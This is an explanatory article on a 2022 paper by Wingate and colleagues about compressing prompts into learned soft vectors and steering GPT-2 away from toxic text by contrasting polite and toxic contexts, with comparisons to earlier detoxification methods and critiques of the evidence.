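# David Wingate on prompt compression and contrastive conditioning to reduce toxicity in language models

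## Steering language models and measuring toxicity before October 2022

*Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (2022), by David Wingate, Mohammad Shoeybi and Taylor Sorensen, presents two methods for controlling what a language model writes. The first replaces a long prompt with a few learned vectors that affect the model in nearly the same way. The second steers a model away from toxic text by comparing how likely each next word is after a polite passage and after a toxic one. Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University (BYU), did the work while at the chip maker Nvidia, where Shoeybi also worked. Sorensen contributed from BYU before moving to the University of Washington.

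Wingate and his coauthors posted the paper on 6 October 2022, and it appeared that December in the Findings of EMNLP, a publication series of a large conference on language processing. BYU's page *David Wingate* describes research that applies language models to racism, conspiracy thinking and political polarization. Prompt compression and contrastive conditioning both build on methods that other groups developed over the previous three years.

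### Tokens, prompts and soft prompts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Researchers often use nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together cover about 90% of the probability, to exclude very unlikely ones.

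A prompt is text that comes before a language model's output and conditions it. The model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so the prompt affects every prediction. After several polite sentences, a model gives polite words more probability, and after a few solved examples of a task, it will often solve the next one in the same way. Processing the prompt takes computation, and its tokens use up part of the model's limited input. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most of the work below, can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, including the prompt.

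Ordinary text of this sort is a hard prompt. A transformer, the neural network design behind these models, converts each token of text into a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a block of new vectors, called a soft prompt, ahead of the vectors for the input text. They froze the model and adjusted only the soft prompt, by gradient descent, until the model gave the right answers on a labelled dataset. If each vector has e numbers, an input of n tokens is an n × e matrix, and a soft prompt of length k is a k × e matrix placed on top of it. The learned vectors need not match any word in the vocabulary, and Lester and colleagues found them hard to interpret.

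A five-token soft prompt for the largest version of Google's T5 model has only 20,480 numbers, whereas retraining the whole model for a task means storing another 11 billion. In that model, prompt tuning matched full retraining on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, but it lagged in smaller models. Most models needed more than one soft token to do well and gained little from more than 20, but the largest did well with just one. This was early evidence that a single vector can convey a lot of instruction, at least in a large model with a labelled task to learn from. Wingate and colleagues also used soft prompts, but trained them to imitate an existing prompt instead.

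### Comparing distributions

To say that one prompt imitates another, or that a steered model has stayed close to the original, researchers need a way to compare probability distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x) / q(x))

where the sum runs over all tokens x. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, with p = (0.8, 0.2) and q = (0.5, 0.5). Then the divergence is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. It is also lopsided: swapping p and q gives 0.22. Each term carries the weight p(x), so q pays most for neglecting the tokens that p makes likely.

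Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a model that gave every token of a passage a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Steering researchers commonly compute the perplexity of generated text under a second, larger model and treat a low value as a sign of fluency. This is a rough proxy, since dull, repetitive text can also have low perplexity.

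### How researchers measured toxicity

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues introduced the standard toxicity test in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each for toxicity. Because toxic sentences are rare online, they drew 25,000 from each of four equal score ranges, 100,000 in all, and cut each sentence in half. The first half, 11.7 tokens long on average, became the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic and 77,000 are not.

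The scores came from the Perspective API, an automatic service run by Google's Jigsaw unit. The API's scores later proved unstable. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites returns a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability. Gehman and colleagues count scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic.

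For each prompt, the model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and the service scores them all. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts that yield at least one toxic continuation. Some researchers, including Wingate and colleagues, also report average toxicity, the mean of all the scores. The maximum and the mean can differ widely. If 24 continuations score 0.05 and one scores 0.9, the maximum is 0.9 and the mean is 0.084. The maximum describes the worst case, and it rises with the number of continuations even if the model stays the same.

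Plain models did badly on this test. On non-toxic prompts, the smallest GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and produced something toxic for 48% of prompts. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 88%. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, scored almost the same.

Gehman and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with their own toxicity ratings. The correlation was 0.83 on 100 human-written documents but 0.65 on 100 texts by GPT-2, and the test scores machine-written text. Earlier studies that they cite had found that toxicity detectors overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity ("I'm a gay man") and of text in African American English. A method can therefore lower its score partly by avoiding such text. The test still became the common way to measure toxicity in language models. For example, Google's researchers used the same dataset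 and service in *GLaM* (2021) to evaluate one of the company's large language models.

### PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and Quark

One way to make a model less toxic is to change its weights by further training. The other, decode-time steering, leaves the weights alone and changes the probabilities of the next token during generation. Much of the decode-time work starts from Bayes' rule. If a is the attribute one wants, such as "not toxic", then

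p(x | a) ∝ p(x) p(a | x)

The language model supplies p(x), and an attribute classifier supplies p(a | x), which scores how well a candidate text fits the attribute. The methods differ mainly in where they get the classifier.

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered a language model with a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. Before each new token, their method, PPLM, uses the gradient of the classifier's score to adjust the model's stored record of the text so far, making the desired attribute more likely. It typically repeats this adjustment 3 to 10 times per token. Without a constraint, the adjustments soon produce nonsense that the classifier scores highly, so they added a KL penalty that keeps the altered predictions close to the original ones. PPLM needs access to the model's internals, and it is slow. Gehman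 and colleagues measured 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, did without gradients at generation time. They trained a smaller language model on labelled text with a code in front of each passage, one code for the wanted class and another for the unwanted. During generation this auxiliary model reads the text so far under each code. Bayes' rule then turns its two sets of probabilities into a classifier score for every candidate token at once, and the main model's distribution becomes

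P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) ∝ P_LM(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · P(c | x₁, …, xₜ)^ω

where P_LM is the main model's probability, c is the wanted class and the exponent ω sets the steering strength. Suppose, leaving the earlier text aside, that a word has probability 0.02 under the wanted code and 0.08 under the unwanted one. The classifier gives it 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2. A word with the reverse pattern gets 0.8. At ω = 1 the second word gains a factor of 4 over the first, and at ω = 2 a factor of 16.

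When Krause and colleagues trained the auxiliary model on film reviews, it favoured film words under both codes, but the division cancelled that preference and left only the difference in sentiment. Steering the largest GPT-2 took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 3.1 for PPLM. Human raters scored the output at 1.17 for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 3, down from 1.45, and saw no loss of quality.

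Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2: an expert on about 1.4 million non-toxic comments and an anti-expert on about 160,000 toxic ones. Their method, DExperts, multiplies the base model's probability for each token by a ratio:

P̃(xₜ) ∝ P(xₜ) · (P⁺(xₜ) / P⁻(xₜ))^α

Here P⁺ comes from the expert and P⁻ from the anti-expert, and all three models receive the same preceding text. With α = 2, the value used in the main experiments, a token to which the expert assigns half the probability that the anti-expert does keeps a quarter of its weight before rescaling. The method needs only output probabilities, so it also works on a model behind a commercial interface. It cut the expected maximum toxicity of GPT-3 Ada from 0.525 to 0.293. About 650 toxic comments were enough to reduce GPT-2's toxicity to roughly GeDi's level.

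Liu and colleagues compared the three decode-time methods on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They used 10,000 non-toxic prompts for each method except PPLM, which they tested on 1,000 because it requires more computation.

| Method | What it needs | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | nothing | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| PPLM | a classifier and gradients through the model | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 |
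| GeDi | an auxiliary model that learned from labelled text | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts (large) | an expert and an anti-expert model | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |

PPLM hardly changes the score here. Gehman and colleagues had found it the best of their methods, with an expected maximum of 0.32 on non-toxic prompts against 0.51 for plain GPT-2. However, they ran it on the smallest GPT-2 and drew 10 continuations per prompt, against 25 for the baseline, and drawing fewer continuations lowers the expected maximum by itself. Liu and colleagues retrained the classifier for a larger model. Neither experiment isolates the cause, and any claim that rests on matching "PPLM's score" warrants caution because the two scores are very different. GeDi's perplexity of 60 also seems inconsistent with the good ratings it received from human raters in Krause and colleagues' study. Krause and colleagues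 had always picked the most likely token, while Liu and colleagues sampled, which may explain part of the difference.

Retraining the model reduced toxicity further. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output. The model writes continuations, the Perspective API scores them, and the program sorts them by toxicity into five groups, each with its own marker token. The model then trains to reproduce each group's text after that group's marker, with a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. At test time, it is given the marker for the least toxic group. After many rounds of training, GPT-2 Large reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.196, compared with 0.218 for PPO, a more conventional reinforcement learning method.

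Quark had an advantage in this comparison because the service that graded the test had also supplied the training signal. Human raters saw a smaller gap, judging Quark's text less toxic than that of DExperts in 14% of comparisons and more toxic in 10%. The perplexities used to measure fluency, 12.47 for Quark and 32.41 for DExperts, are probably not comparable. Lu and colleagues copied the older methods' perplexities from Liu and colleagues but list plain GPT-2 at 11.31, where the earlier paper has 25.45. Wingate and colleagues nonetheless considered PPO and Quark the best methods available, with the reservation that such training needs a reward function fixed in advance, which one may not have.

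### Context distillation

Two earlier works come especially close to the 2022 proposals, though Wingate and colleagues cite neither. In one, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wanted a model to behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They found that a long prompt was surprisingly effective. It contained 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite and accurate. But the prompt took up room in the context window and required extra computation at every use.

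The obvious remedy is to train the model on the prompt's text. Askell and colleagues explain why that does something else. Show a model the numbers 1 to 63 as a prompt, and it expects 64 next. Train it on the same list, and it learns that texts tend to look like that list; starting afresh, it has no reason to open with 64. They wanted the first effect in permanent form, so they trained the weights θ to minimise

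L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ pθ(X))

where p₀ is the original model, C the fixed prompt and X text from a large corpus. The trained model sees X alone and has to predict what the original predicted when it saw C first. Askell and colleagues called this context distillation.

They gave their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the prompt followed by text, half of it general training data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. At each position in the text, they stored the model's 50 most likely next tokens and grouped all others into a 51st category. They then trained models of every size on these stored predictions, so a small model learned from a much larger one as well as from the prompt.

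Distillation kept most of the prompt's effect. On 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, scored with an open-source detector instead of Perspective, average toxicity rose with model size in plain models. Both prompting and distillation lowered it, by similar amounts in the large models. On toxic prompts, the reduction grew with model size. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of both methods, because the prompted and distilled models also received an explicit request for a non-toxic completion, and the plain models did not. In direct comparisons, paid raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which is slight evidence that distillation lost some of the prompt's effect.

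The prompt's influence is now stored in billions of weights. An operator who wants a second prompt must train a second model, and can't extract the first prompt to combine it with another. Wingate and colleagues later kept almost the same loss but trained a few vectors outside the model instead of its weights.

### Self-diagnosis and self-debiasing

The other precedent, for steering, is *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, in which Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) asked whether a language model has already learned enough about toxic text to steer itself away from it. GeDi and DExperts, by contrast, both need extra models and labelled comments.

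They began with recognition. They showed a model a text in quotation marks, asked whether it contained, for instance, "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

p(attribute | text) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

The texts were sentences generated by GPT-2, 20,000 for each of six attributes that Perspective scores, half with the highest scores and half with the lowest. Accuracy rose steeply with model size. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, while GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 72.7% and the 11-billion-parameter T5 averaged 87.3%. Because the task leaves out borderline sentences and uses Perspective's scores as the right answers, these figures measure agreement with Perspective on clear cases. Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. Dropping the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" lowered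 it for nearly every model, but larger models still tended to do better under all the variations.

Self-debiasing puts the same knowledge to work during generation. The model reads the input x twice, once as it stands and once behind a sentence announcing that the following text contains the unwanted attribute. The second reading makes undesirable words likelier. For each candidate word w one computes

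Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | bad prefix, x)

and the new distribution is

p̃(w | x) ∝ α(Δ(w)) · p(w | x), with α(Δ) = 1 if Δ ≥ 0 and α(Δ) = e^(λΔ) otherwise.

A word keeps its full weight if the bad prefix doesn't make it more likely. Otherwise it loses weight, and it loses more when λ is larger. If the prefix raises a word's probability from 0.10 to 0.16, then Δ = −0.06 and the word keeps 55% of its weight at λ = 10. At λ = 100 the formula gives 0.25%, but Schick and colleagues set a minimum of 1% in their experiments. To suppress several attributes at once, they used each word's lowest Δ across the attribute descriptions.

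The rule uses the difference between two probabilities, whereas GeDi and DExperts use ratios. As a result, it penalizes rare words only slightly. If the bad prefix raises a word's probability tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, the word still keeps 91% of its weight at λ = 100.

Schick and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on the 1,225 prompts for which all five plain models in the study by Gehman and colleagues had produced highly toxic text. The first row below shows results for the model without debiasing. Perplexity here measures how well the steered model predicts ordinary Wikipedia text, so it is not comparable with the fluency scores in the earlier table.

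| Setting | Continuations that Perspective rates toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 XL | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| λ = 10 | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| λ = 50 | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| λ = 100 | 29.5% | 21.4 |

Banning a list of 403 words lowered the rate to 44.5%, about as much as the weakest debiasing setting did, while further training on clean documents lowered it only to 51.5%. Human raters judged continuations of 100 of the prompts and found 39.0% toxic without debiasing and 19.7% toxic at the strongest setting. Perspective's figures for the same texts were 69% and 31%. Both rates fell by roughly half, but Perspective's were much higher. The raters found the debiased text, if anything, slightly more fluent, despite its higher perplexity.

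Schick and colleagues asked the model for bad text and then avoided it. They argued that directly asking for text that isn't bad fails, partly because the models of the time handled negation poorly. A sentence saying that the following text is not racist also invites text with some connection to racism, since there would otherwise be no reason to say so. That objection to negated descriptions doesn't apply to a context of polite sentences, which Wingate and colleagues would later contrast with a toxic one.

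## How a long prompt is compressed into a few learned vectors

To compress a prompt, Wingate and colleagues freeze the model and replace the prompt's tokens with n new vectors. They then adjust the vectors until the model predicts nearly the same continuations as it did with the original prompt. Lester and colleagues' prompt tuning needs a dataset with correct answers, but this method uses the model's own predictions from the original prompt as the answers, so it can train on almost any text.

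### The training objective

Training repeats one short cycle. A program draws a passage from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of varied text, and runs the model on it twice, once with the hard prompt in front and once with the n vectors. At each position in the passage, the two runs yield two distributions for the next token. The program computes the KL divergence between them and moves the vectors a small step in the direction that reduces it. The aim is

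min over θₙ of E[ KL( p(x | x_h) ‖ q(x | θₙ) ) ]

where x_h is the hard prompt, θₙ the block of n vectors and x a passage. The distribution after the hard prompt is p, the one after the vectors is q, and E averages over passages.

With a vocabulary of two words, a polite prompt might give "kind" a probability of 0.7 and "rude" 0.3 at some point in a passage. Untrained vectors that give 0.4 and 0.6 would produce a divergence of 0.18 nats, compared with 0.006 for vectors that give 0.65 and 0.35.

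Wingate and colleagues ran 75,000 steps of Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, for each prompt. This took 1 to 4 hours on a single A100 or V100 graphics processor, depending on the model. Each prompt has to be compressed separately for each model size, because GPT-2 models of different sizes use vectors of different lengths. The researchers suggest that people could share compressed prompts in a library, but each entry would work with only one model.

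The choice of training text probably affects what a compressed prompt retains. Most passages in the Pile are unrelated to any particular prompt, so a single fact from the prompt will rarely change the predictions for them, and retaining that fact will rarely reduce the loss. The prompt's tone or general subject can slightly change many predictions, so the vectors will probably pick up tone and subject first.

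### The claim to be first

Wingate and colleagues use nearly the same loss that Askell and colleagues had used for context distillation ten months earlier, and with the same motive. But they describe their paper as, to their knowledge, "the first work to directly explore prompt compression".

Two other groups had worked on the problem in 2022. In June, Choi, Jo and colleagues (2022) trained fixed prompts into the weights of a T5 model with 220 million parameters. Their paper is titled *Prompt Injection*, a phrase that now usually refers to an attack that slips malicious instructions into a model's input. One copy of the model read the prompt and an input, another read the input alone, and training reduced the KL divergence between their predictions. The trained model did better than a model with no prompt but clearly worse than one that could read the prompt. Choi and colleagues believed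 they were the first to distil between a teacher and a student with different inputs, but Askell and colleagues had already done so.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022), which appeared the month before Wingate's paper, used the same general approach to remove task instructions from the input of an 11-billion-parameter model. On ten tasks, the model's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 9.0 without instructions to 34.7 after distillation, compared with 43.4 with the instructions in its input. Distillation reduced the number of tokens needed by a factor of 11.1.

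So the claim is too broad if prompt compression means getting a prompt's effect without processing the whole prompt. A narrower version holds up better, because all three earlier groups changed the model's weights, while Wingate and colleagues put the prompt's effect into a few separate learned vectors and left the model unchanged. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, class the paper as a form of context distillation and note this difference as its distinctive feature.

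The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the compression objective from Wingate's paper as its simple example of learning soft prompts by compression. The survey *Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the method among soft-prompt compressors but calls it "contrastive conditioning", which is the name of the paper's other idea.

### What compression saves, and the size of a soft token

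Compression saves computation when the model generates text. A transformer's attention step compares tokens with one another, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the input's length. The toxic prompt that Wingate and colleagues use for steering has about 900 tokens. If 100 tokens of text follow it, attention computation is proportional to 1,000², or a million. Replacing the prompt with one soft token reduces this to 101², or about 10,000. Computation in other parts of the network grows only in proportion to length, so it falls by closer to a factor of ten. Compression also frees about 900 of GPT-2's 1,024 positions, which matters more for this prompt because the full version leaves only about 124 for everything else.

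An operator can get part of the saving in computation without compression. Mu and colleagues point out that a server can store the model's internal results for a prompt and reuse them, but each stored prompt takes up more memory.

Wingate and colleagues don't work out how many times a compressed prompt must be used before the savings offset the training. In *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025) put this break-even point at about 481 uses for a different procedure, which compresses a long prompt into one token with only 100 to 180 training queries. They found that the wait for the first word of output fell by 28% to 59% with a prompt of about 1,584 tokens and by 10% to 23% with one of about 337. These savings are much smaller than the count of token pairs would suggest.

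Compressing a 900-token prompt into one soft token reduces the number of positions 900-fold but saves almost nothing in raw storage, because a soft token is a whole vector and takes far more bits than an ordinary token. An ordinary token is a choice from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, which amounts to at most 15.6 bits, so 900 of them carry at most about 14,000 bits. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GPT-2, gives the vector widths of the four models as 768, 1,024, 1,280 and 1,600. At 16 bits per number, one vector has between 12,288 and 25,600 bits, roughly as much as the entire prompt.

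In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a vector's storage capacity a model can use. They trained one vector per text so that a frozen model would reproduce the text from it, then looked for the longest passages the model could recover with more than 99% of tokens correct. For passages from books, the limit was 80 tokens for Pythia-160M, 160 for Pythia-1.4B and 1,568 for Llama-3.1-8B. The two Pythia models are close in size to the smallest and largest GPT-2.

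### What a compressed prompt retains

Wingate and colleagues first measured how well the vectors imitate a prompt. They compressed random prompts from the Pile to various lengths n and computed the KL divergence on other random Pile sentences. The divergence fell steadily as n grew and was similar across all four GPT-2 models for a given n. This confirms that the training works and doesn't depend on a particular model size.

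The test is limited, though, because it measures the same quantity that training minimises, on the same kind of text. The prompts also varied a lot in length, with a median of 274 words and a mean of 916, and the longest do not fit in GPT-2's context window.

To find out what gets lost, they wrote a paragraph of about 100 words on Frank and Cindy, two bakers in Paris who love to travel. They compressed it to different lengths for GPT-2 XL and asked questions about it, averaging the accuracy on each question over 1,000 completions. Nine questions were about specific details, such as the continent the couple haven't visited (Africa) or the site where they post their stories (Facebook), and three were about general themes. Accuracy fell almost steadily as the compressed prompt got shorter, but it fell less on the general questions.

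That pattern is what one would expect from the objective, but the evidence for it is thin. All three general questions have the same answer, travelling, which the paragraph mentions four times. Even a model that had never seen the paragraph might well complete "They love..." with "travelling", but it would be much less likely to guess Africa.

The published list of answers also has errors. In the list, the couple explores new "cities" and tastes new "foods", but in the paragraph they explore new "foods" and taste new "wine". If the scoring followed that list, two of the nine curves for specific details measure the wrong thing. The 1,000 completions make each question's score precise, but the test still covers only one paragraph, twelve questions and one model.

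To test reconstruction on the same paragraph, Wingate and colleagues put the instruction "Now repeat the text:" after the compressed prompt and measured the probability that the model gave each token of the original. They rescaled the results because some words are easy to predict from grammar alone. A score of 0 means the probability was the same as with no context, and 1 means it was the same as after the hard prompt. If a word has a probability of 0.1 with no context, 0.9 after the hard prompt and 0.3 after the compressed one, it scores (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25.

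With 64 vectors, the model recovered much of the gist, including "Frank and Cindy", "bakers", "city of Paris, France" and "cruises". With a single vector, most of the paragraph was lost, but "Frank", "of" and "France" were still clearly more likely than with no context. Words near the beginning tended to be preserved better than later ones.

These results don't quite match the reading test. At n = 1, the words that Wingate and colleagues pick out still include a name and a country, which are specific details, but the theme of travel is missing. What survives compression may depend on position in the text as well as generality. The word "of" is also a reason for some caution about the scale, because when the hard prompt barely changes a word's probability, the denominator is tiny and a trivial shift can produce a high score.

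The details are probably lost because of how the vectors were trained, not because they lack room. The paragraph is short enough that, going by the results of Kuratov and colleagues, a model of about this size could reproduce nearly all of it from one vector trained for that purpose. Wingate and colleagues trained their vectors to match predictions on unrelated web text, which does little to make them store details such as Facebook or Africa.

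Dong and colleagues offer some support for this reading. They compressed role-playing instructions into one token for Llama-3.1-8B and had another model compare its answers with reference answers. Llama won 69% of the comparisons with the full prompt, 55% with a token trained only to match the model's predictions, and 66% with a token also trained to help the model reconstruct the prompt's wording. With a token trained only for reconstruction, it won around 20%, which suggests that a token that lets a model recite a prompt won't necessarily make the model follow it.

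### Combining two compressed prompts

Wingate and colleagues tested whether separately compressed prompts can be used together. They took two contexts, one that primes the model for negative sentiment and one made up of sentences about cats, and compressed each to 32 vectors. The model then continued the phrase "I thought the movie was" with one compressed context in front, with both joined, or with neither. They generated 100 continuations per condition and recorded the share with negative sentiment and the share containing the word "cat".

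| Context in front | Hard: negative | Hard: "cat" | Compressed: negative | Compressed: "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative only | 0.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Cats only | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

With no context, the shares were 0.20 for negative sentiment and 0 for cats.

Each compressed prompt works well on its own. Wingate and colleagues note that the compressed versions do best on both attributes, and suggest that compression may distil a context to its most common element. But with only 100 samples, chance could produce differences of this size (0.94 against 0.92 and 0.69 against 0.60).

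The drop in the combined condition is too large for that explanation. Adding the negative context reduced mentions of cats from 0.69 to 0.23 with compressed prompts, but only from 0.60 to 0.50 with hard prompts. Negative sentiment was somewhat higher with the compressed pair, at 0.76 compared with 0.65 for the hard pair. It seems the negative compressed prompt largely overrode the other one, perhaps because training had placed each block of vectors directly before ordinary text and never beside another block.

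The two attributes are scored separately, and nobody reports how many continuations had both, which is the purpose of combining the prompts. For the hard prompts, the shares of 0.65 and 0.50 add up to 1.15, so at least 15 of the 100 continuations must have been both negative and about cats. For the compressed prompts, 0.76 and 0.23 add up to 0.99, so it is possible that none had both. If the attributes occurred independently, about 17 continuations from the compressed prompts would have had both, compared with 32 or 33 from the hard prompts.

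In the abstract, Wingate and colleagues call compressed prompts "largely compositional" and write that these prompts can control independent aspects of a text. In the body, they claim only that the prompts can be combined "to some degree", which fits the numbers much better. Even this weaker claim rests on a test of one pair of contexts, one opening phrase and one value of n, and ordinary text combined more evenly in that test.

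### The "semantic eigenvector" and the missing theory

Wingate and colleagues sum up their results by analogy, writing that a severely compressed prompt seems to retain a "semantic eigenvector", a summary of whatever in the prompt most affects the text that follows. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. Statisticians use eigenvectors to summarise data. The first captures as much of the variation as any single direction can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains.

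The analogy to eigenvectors suits the objective, which rewards the vectors for capturing the most influential features of a prompt, but it isn't literal. A transformer is not a matrix, and Wingate and colleagues compute no eigenvectors. They also don't check whether two vectors contain what one does plus the next most important feature, as the analogy would imply. They conclude from their results that ordinary tokens are an inefficient way to represent information, and propose training a network that could compress any prompt quickly. Mu and colleagues built a compressor of that kind the following year.

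Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theory behind it. They think one could formally measure how much information a compressed prompt carries about later text, but they don't attempt it. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (2024) later proposed a framework based on rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with how much error one must accept for a given amount of compression. The framework applies to black-box models, which accept only text from their users, so it does not directly cover learned vectors. The practical way to find out how many vectors a prompt needs is still to train compressed prompts of several sizes and test them.

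## Steering away from toxic text with two contrasting contexts

Contrastive conditioning, the other idea in the 2022 paper, steers a language model with two passages of ordinary text, one polite and one toxic. At each step, the method puts each passage in front of the text so far and computes how likely every candidate token is in both cases. It then raises the probability of tokens that are likelier after the polite passage and lowers the probability of those likelier after the toxic one. GeDi and DExperts make a similar comparison using specially trained models, whereas Wingate and colleagues need only the model they want to steer.

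### The formula

Let h be the text so far and x a candidate for the next token. Write p⁺(x) for the model's probability of x after the polite context followed by h, and p⁻(x) for its probability after the toxic context followed by h. The attribute classifier is

c(x) = p⁺(x) / (p⁺(x) + p⁻(x))

and the steered distribution is

p̃(x) ∝ p(x | h) · c(x)^ω

where p(x | h) is the model's own probability with neither context, and ω is the steering strength. The program rescales the results to sum to 1 and draws the next token in the usual way. This takes three runs of the model per token and no training.

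The classifier follows from Bayes' rule under two assumptions. The first is that text after the polite context behaves like non-toxic text in general, and text after the toxic context like toxic text. The second is that, before each new token, the text is as likely to be toxic as not. GeDi, by Krause and colleagues, doesn't make the second assumption, because its classifier also counts the evidence from all earlier tokens, averaged over the length of the text. In principle, GeDi therefore steers harder once a text has started to look toxic, while contrastive conditioning starts again from even odds at every token.

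If a token is equally likely in both contexts, c is 0.5. Since c is at most 1, a token can gain at most a factor of 2^ω over a neutral one, but its weight can fall almost to zero. DExperts multiplies by the ratio p⁺/p⁻, which has no upper limit. Liu and colleagues argue that using the probabilities directly steers better than turning them into a classifier first. Their evidence is a comparison with GeDi, which also differs in its training data and training method, so it doesn't settle the point. Wingate and colleagues don't test multiplying by the ratio directly.

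### A worked example

Suppose that only three tokens can come next: a kind word, an insult and an odd word that doesn't fit the sentence. The numbers are invented.

| | Kind word | Insult | Odd word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| After the polite context (p⁺) | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| After the toxic context (p⁻) | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Classifier score (c) | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
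| Steered probability, ω = 1 | 63% | 34% | 2% |
| Steered probability, ω = 10 | 90% | almost 0% | 10% |

At ω = 1, the products are 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.240, 0.69 × 0.19 = 0.131 and 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009. Dividing each by their sum, 0.380, gives the percentages in the table. The kind word is now the most likely, but the insult still comes up about a third of the time.

At ω = 10, the insult is practically gone, but the odd word has risen from 1% to almost 10%. It is unlikely after either context, but it is nine times likelier after the polite one, and the classifier score depends only on that ratio. The tenth power turns the odd word's small lead in classifier score over the kind word (0.90 against 0.80) into a factor of 3.2. Above ω = 29 or so, the odd word would become likelier than the kind one. Strong steering damages fluency because, as ω grows, the model's own estimate of what fits the sentence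 has less influence on the choice of word.

Liu and colleagues guard against this in DExperts by discarding unlikely tokens before they steer. The insult and the kind word together cover 99% of the model's own probability, so the usual 90% cut-off would remove the odd word at the start. Wingate and colleagues combine the three distributions first and apply any cut-off to the result.

In their sample outputs, they steered GPT-2 models at ω = 10 and gave them an opening from RealToxicityPrompts, "Its editor has written that black people are". The smallest GPT-2 continued with "often misunderstood many wrongly" and GPT-2 Large with "rarely portrayed kind in traditional music". Neither is abusive, but both are poor English. GPT-2 XL produced the more natural "particularly concerned about Donald Trump". There is only one steered sample per model, which is too few to tell how often such errors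 occur.

### What is in the two contexts

The polite context has about 300 words. It opens with a line introducing examples of "kind, generous, polite, uplifting, noble" sentences, followed by lines such as "Everyone loves kittens" and "Patience is a virtue", mixed with single words like "joy" and "grace". The researchers compiled the toxic context by hand from racist, sexist, prejudiced and profane snippets. They varied its spelling, capitalization and grammar so that the model wouldn't pick up an accidental pattern. They tested only three variants and chose the longest and most diverse.

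The comparison cancels whatever the two contexts have in common, but they differ in more than toxicity. The polite one contains a lot about friendship, faith and puppies, so words on those subjects may become more likely for reasons unrelated to avoiding insults. Wingate and colleagues also note that their toxic examples may not match what the Perspective API classifies as toxic.

Steering toward polite text as well as away from toxic text seems to help, judging by an experiment with DExperts. When Liu and colleagues removed the non-toxic expert and steered only away from the toxic one, expected maximum toxicity rose from 0.314 to 0.352 and perplexity from 32 to 52. Generating text directly from the non-toxic expert gave a much higher toxicity of 0.485. These experts are fine-tuned models rather than contexts, but contrastive conditioning also pairs a toxic side with a polite one.

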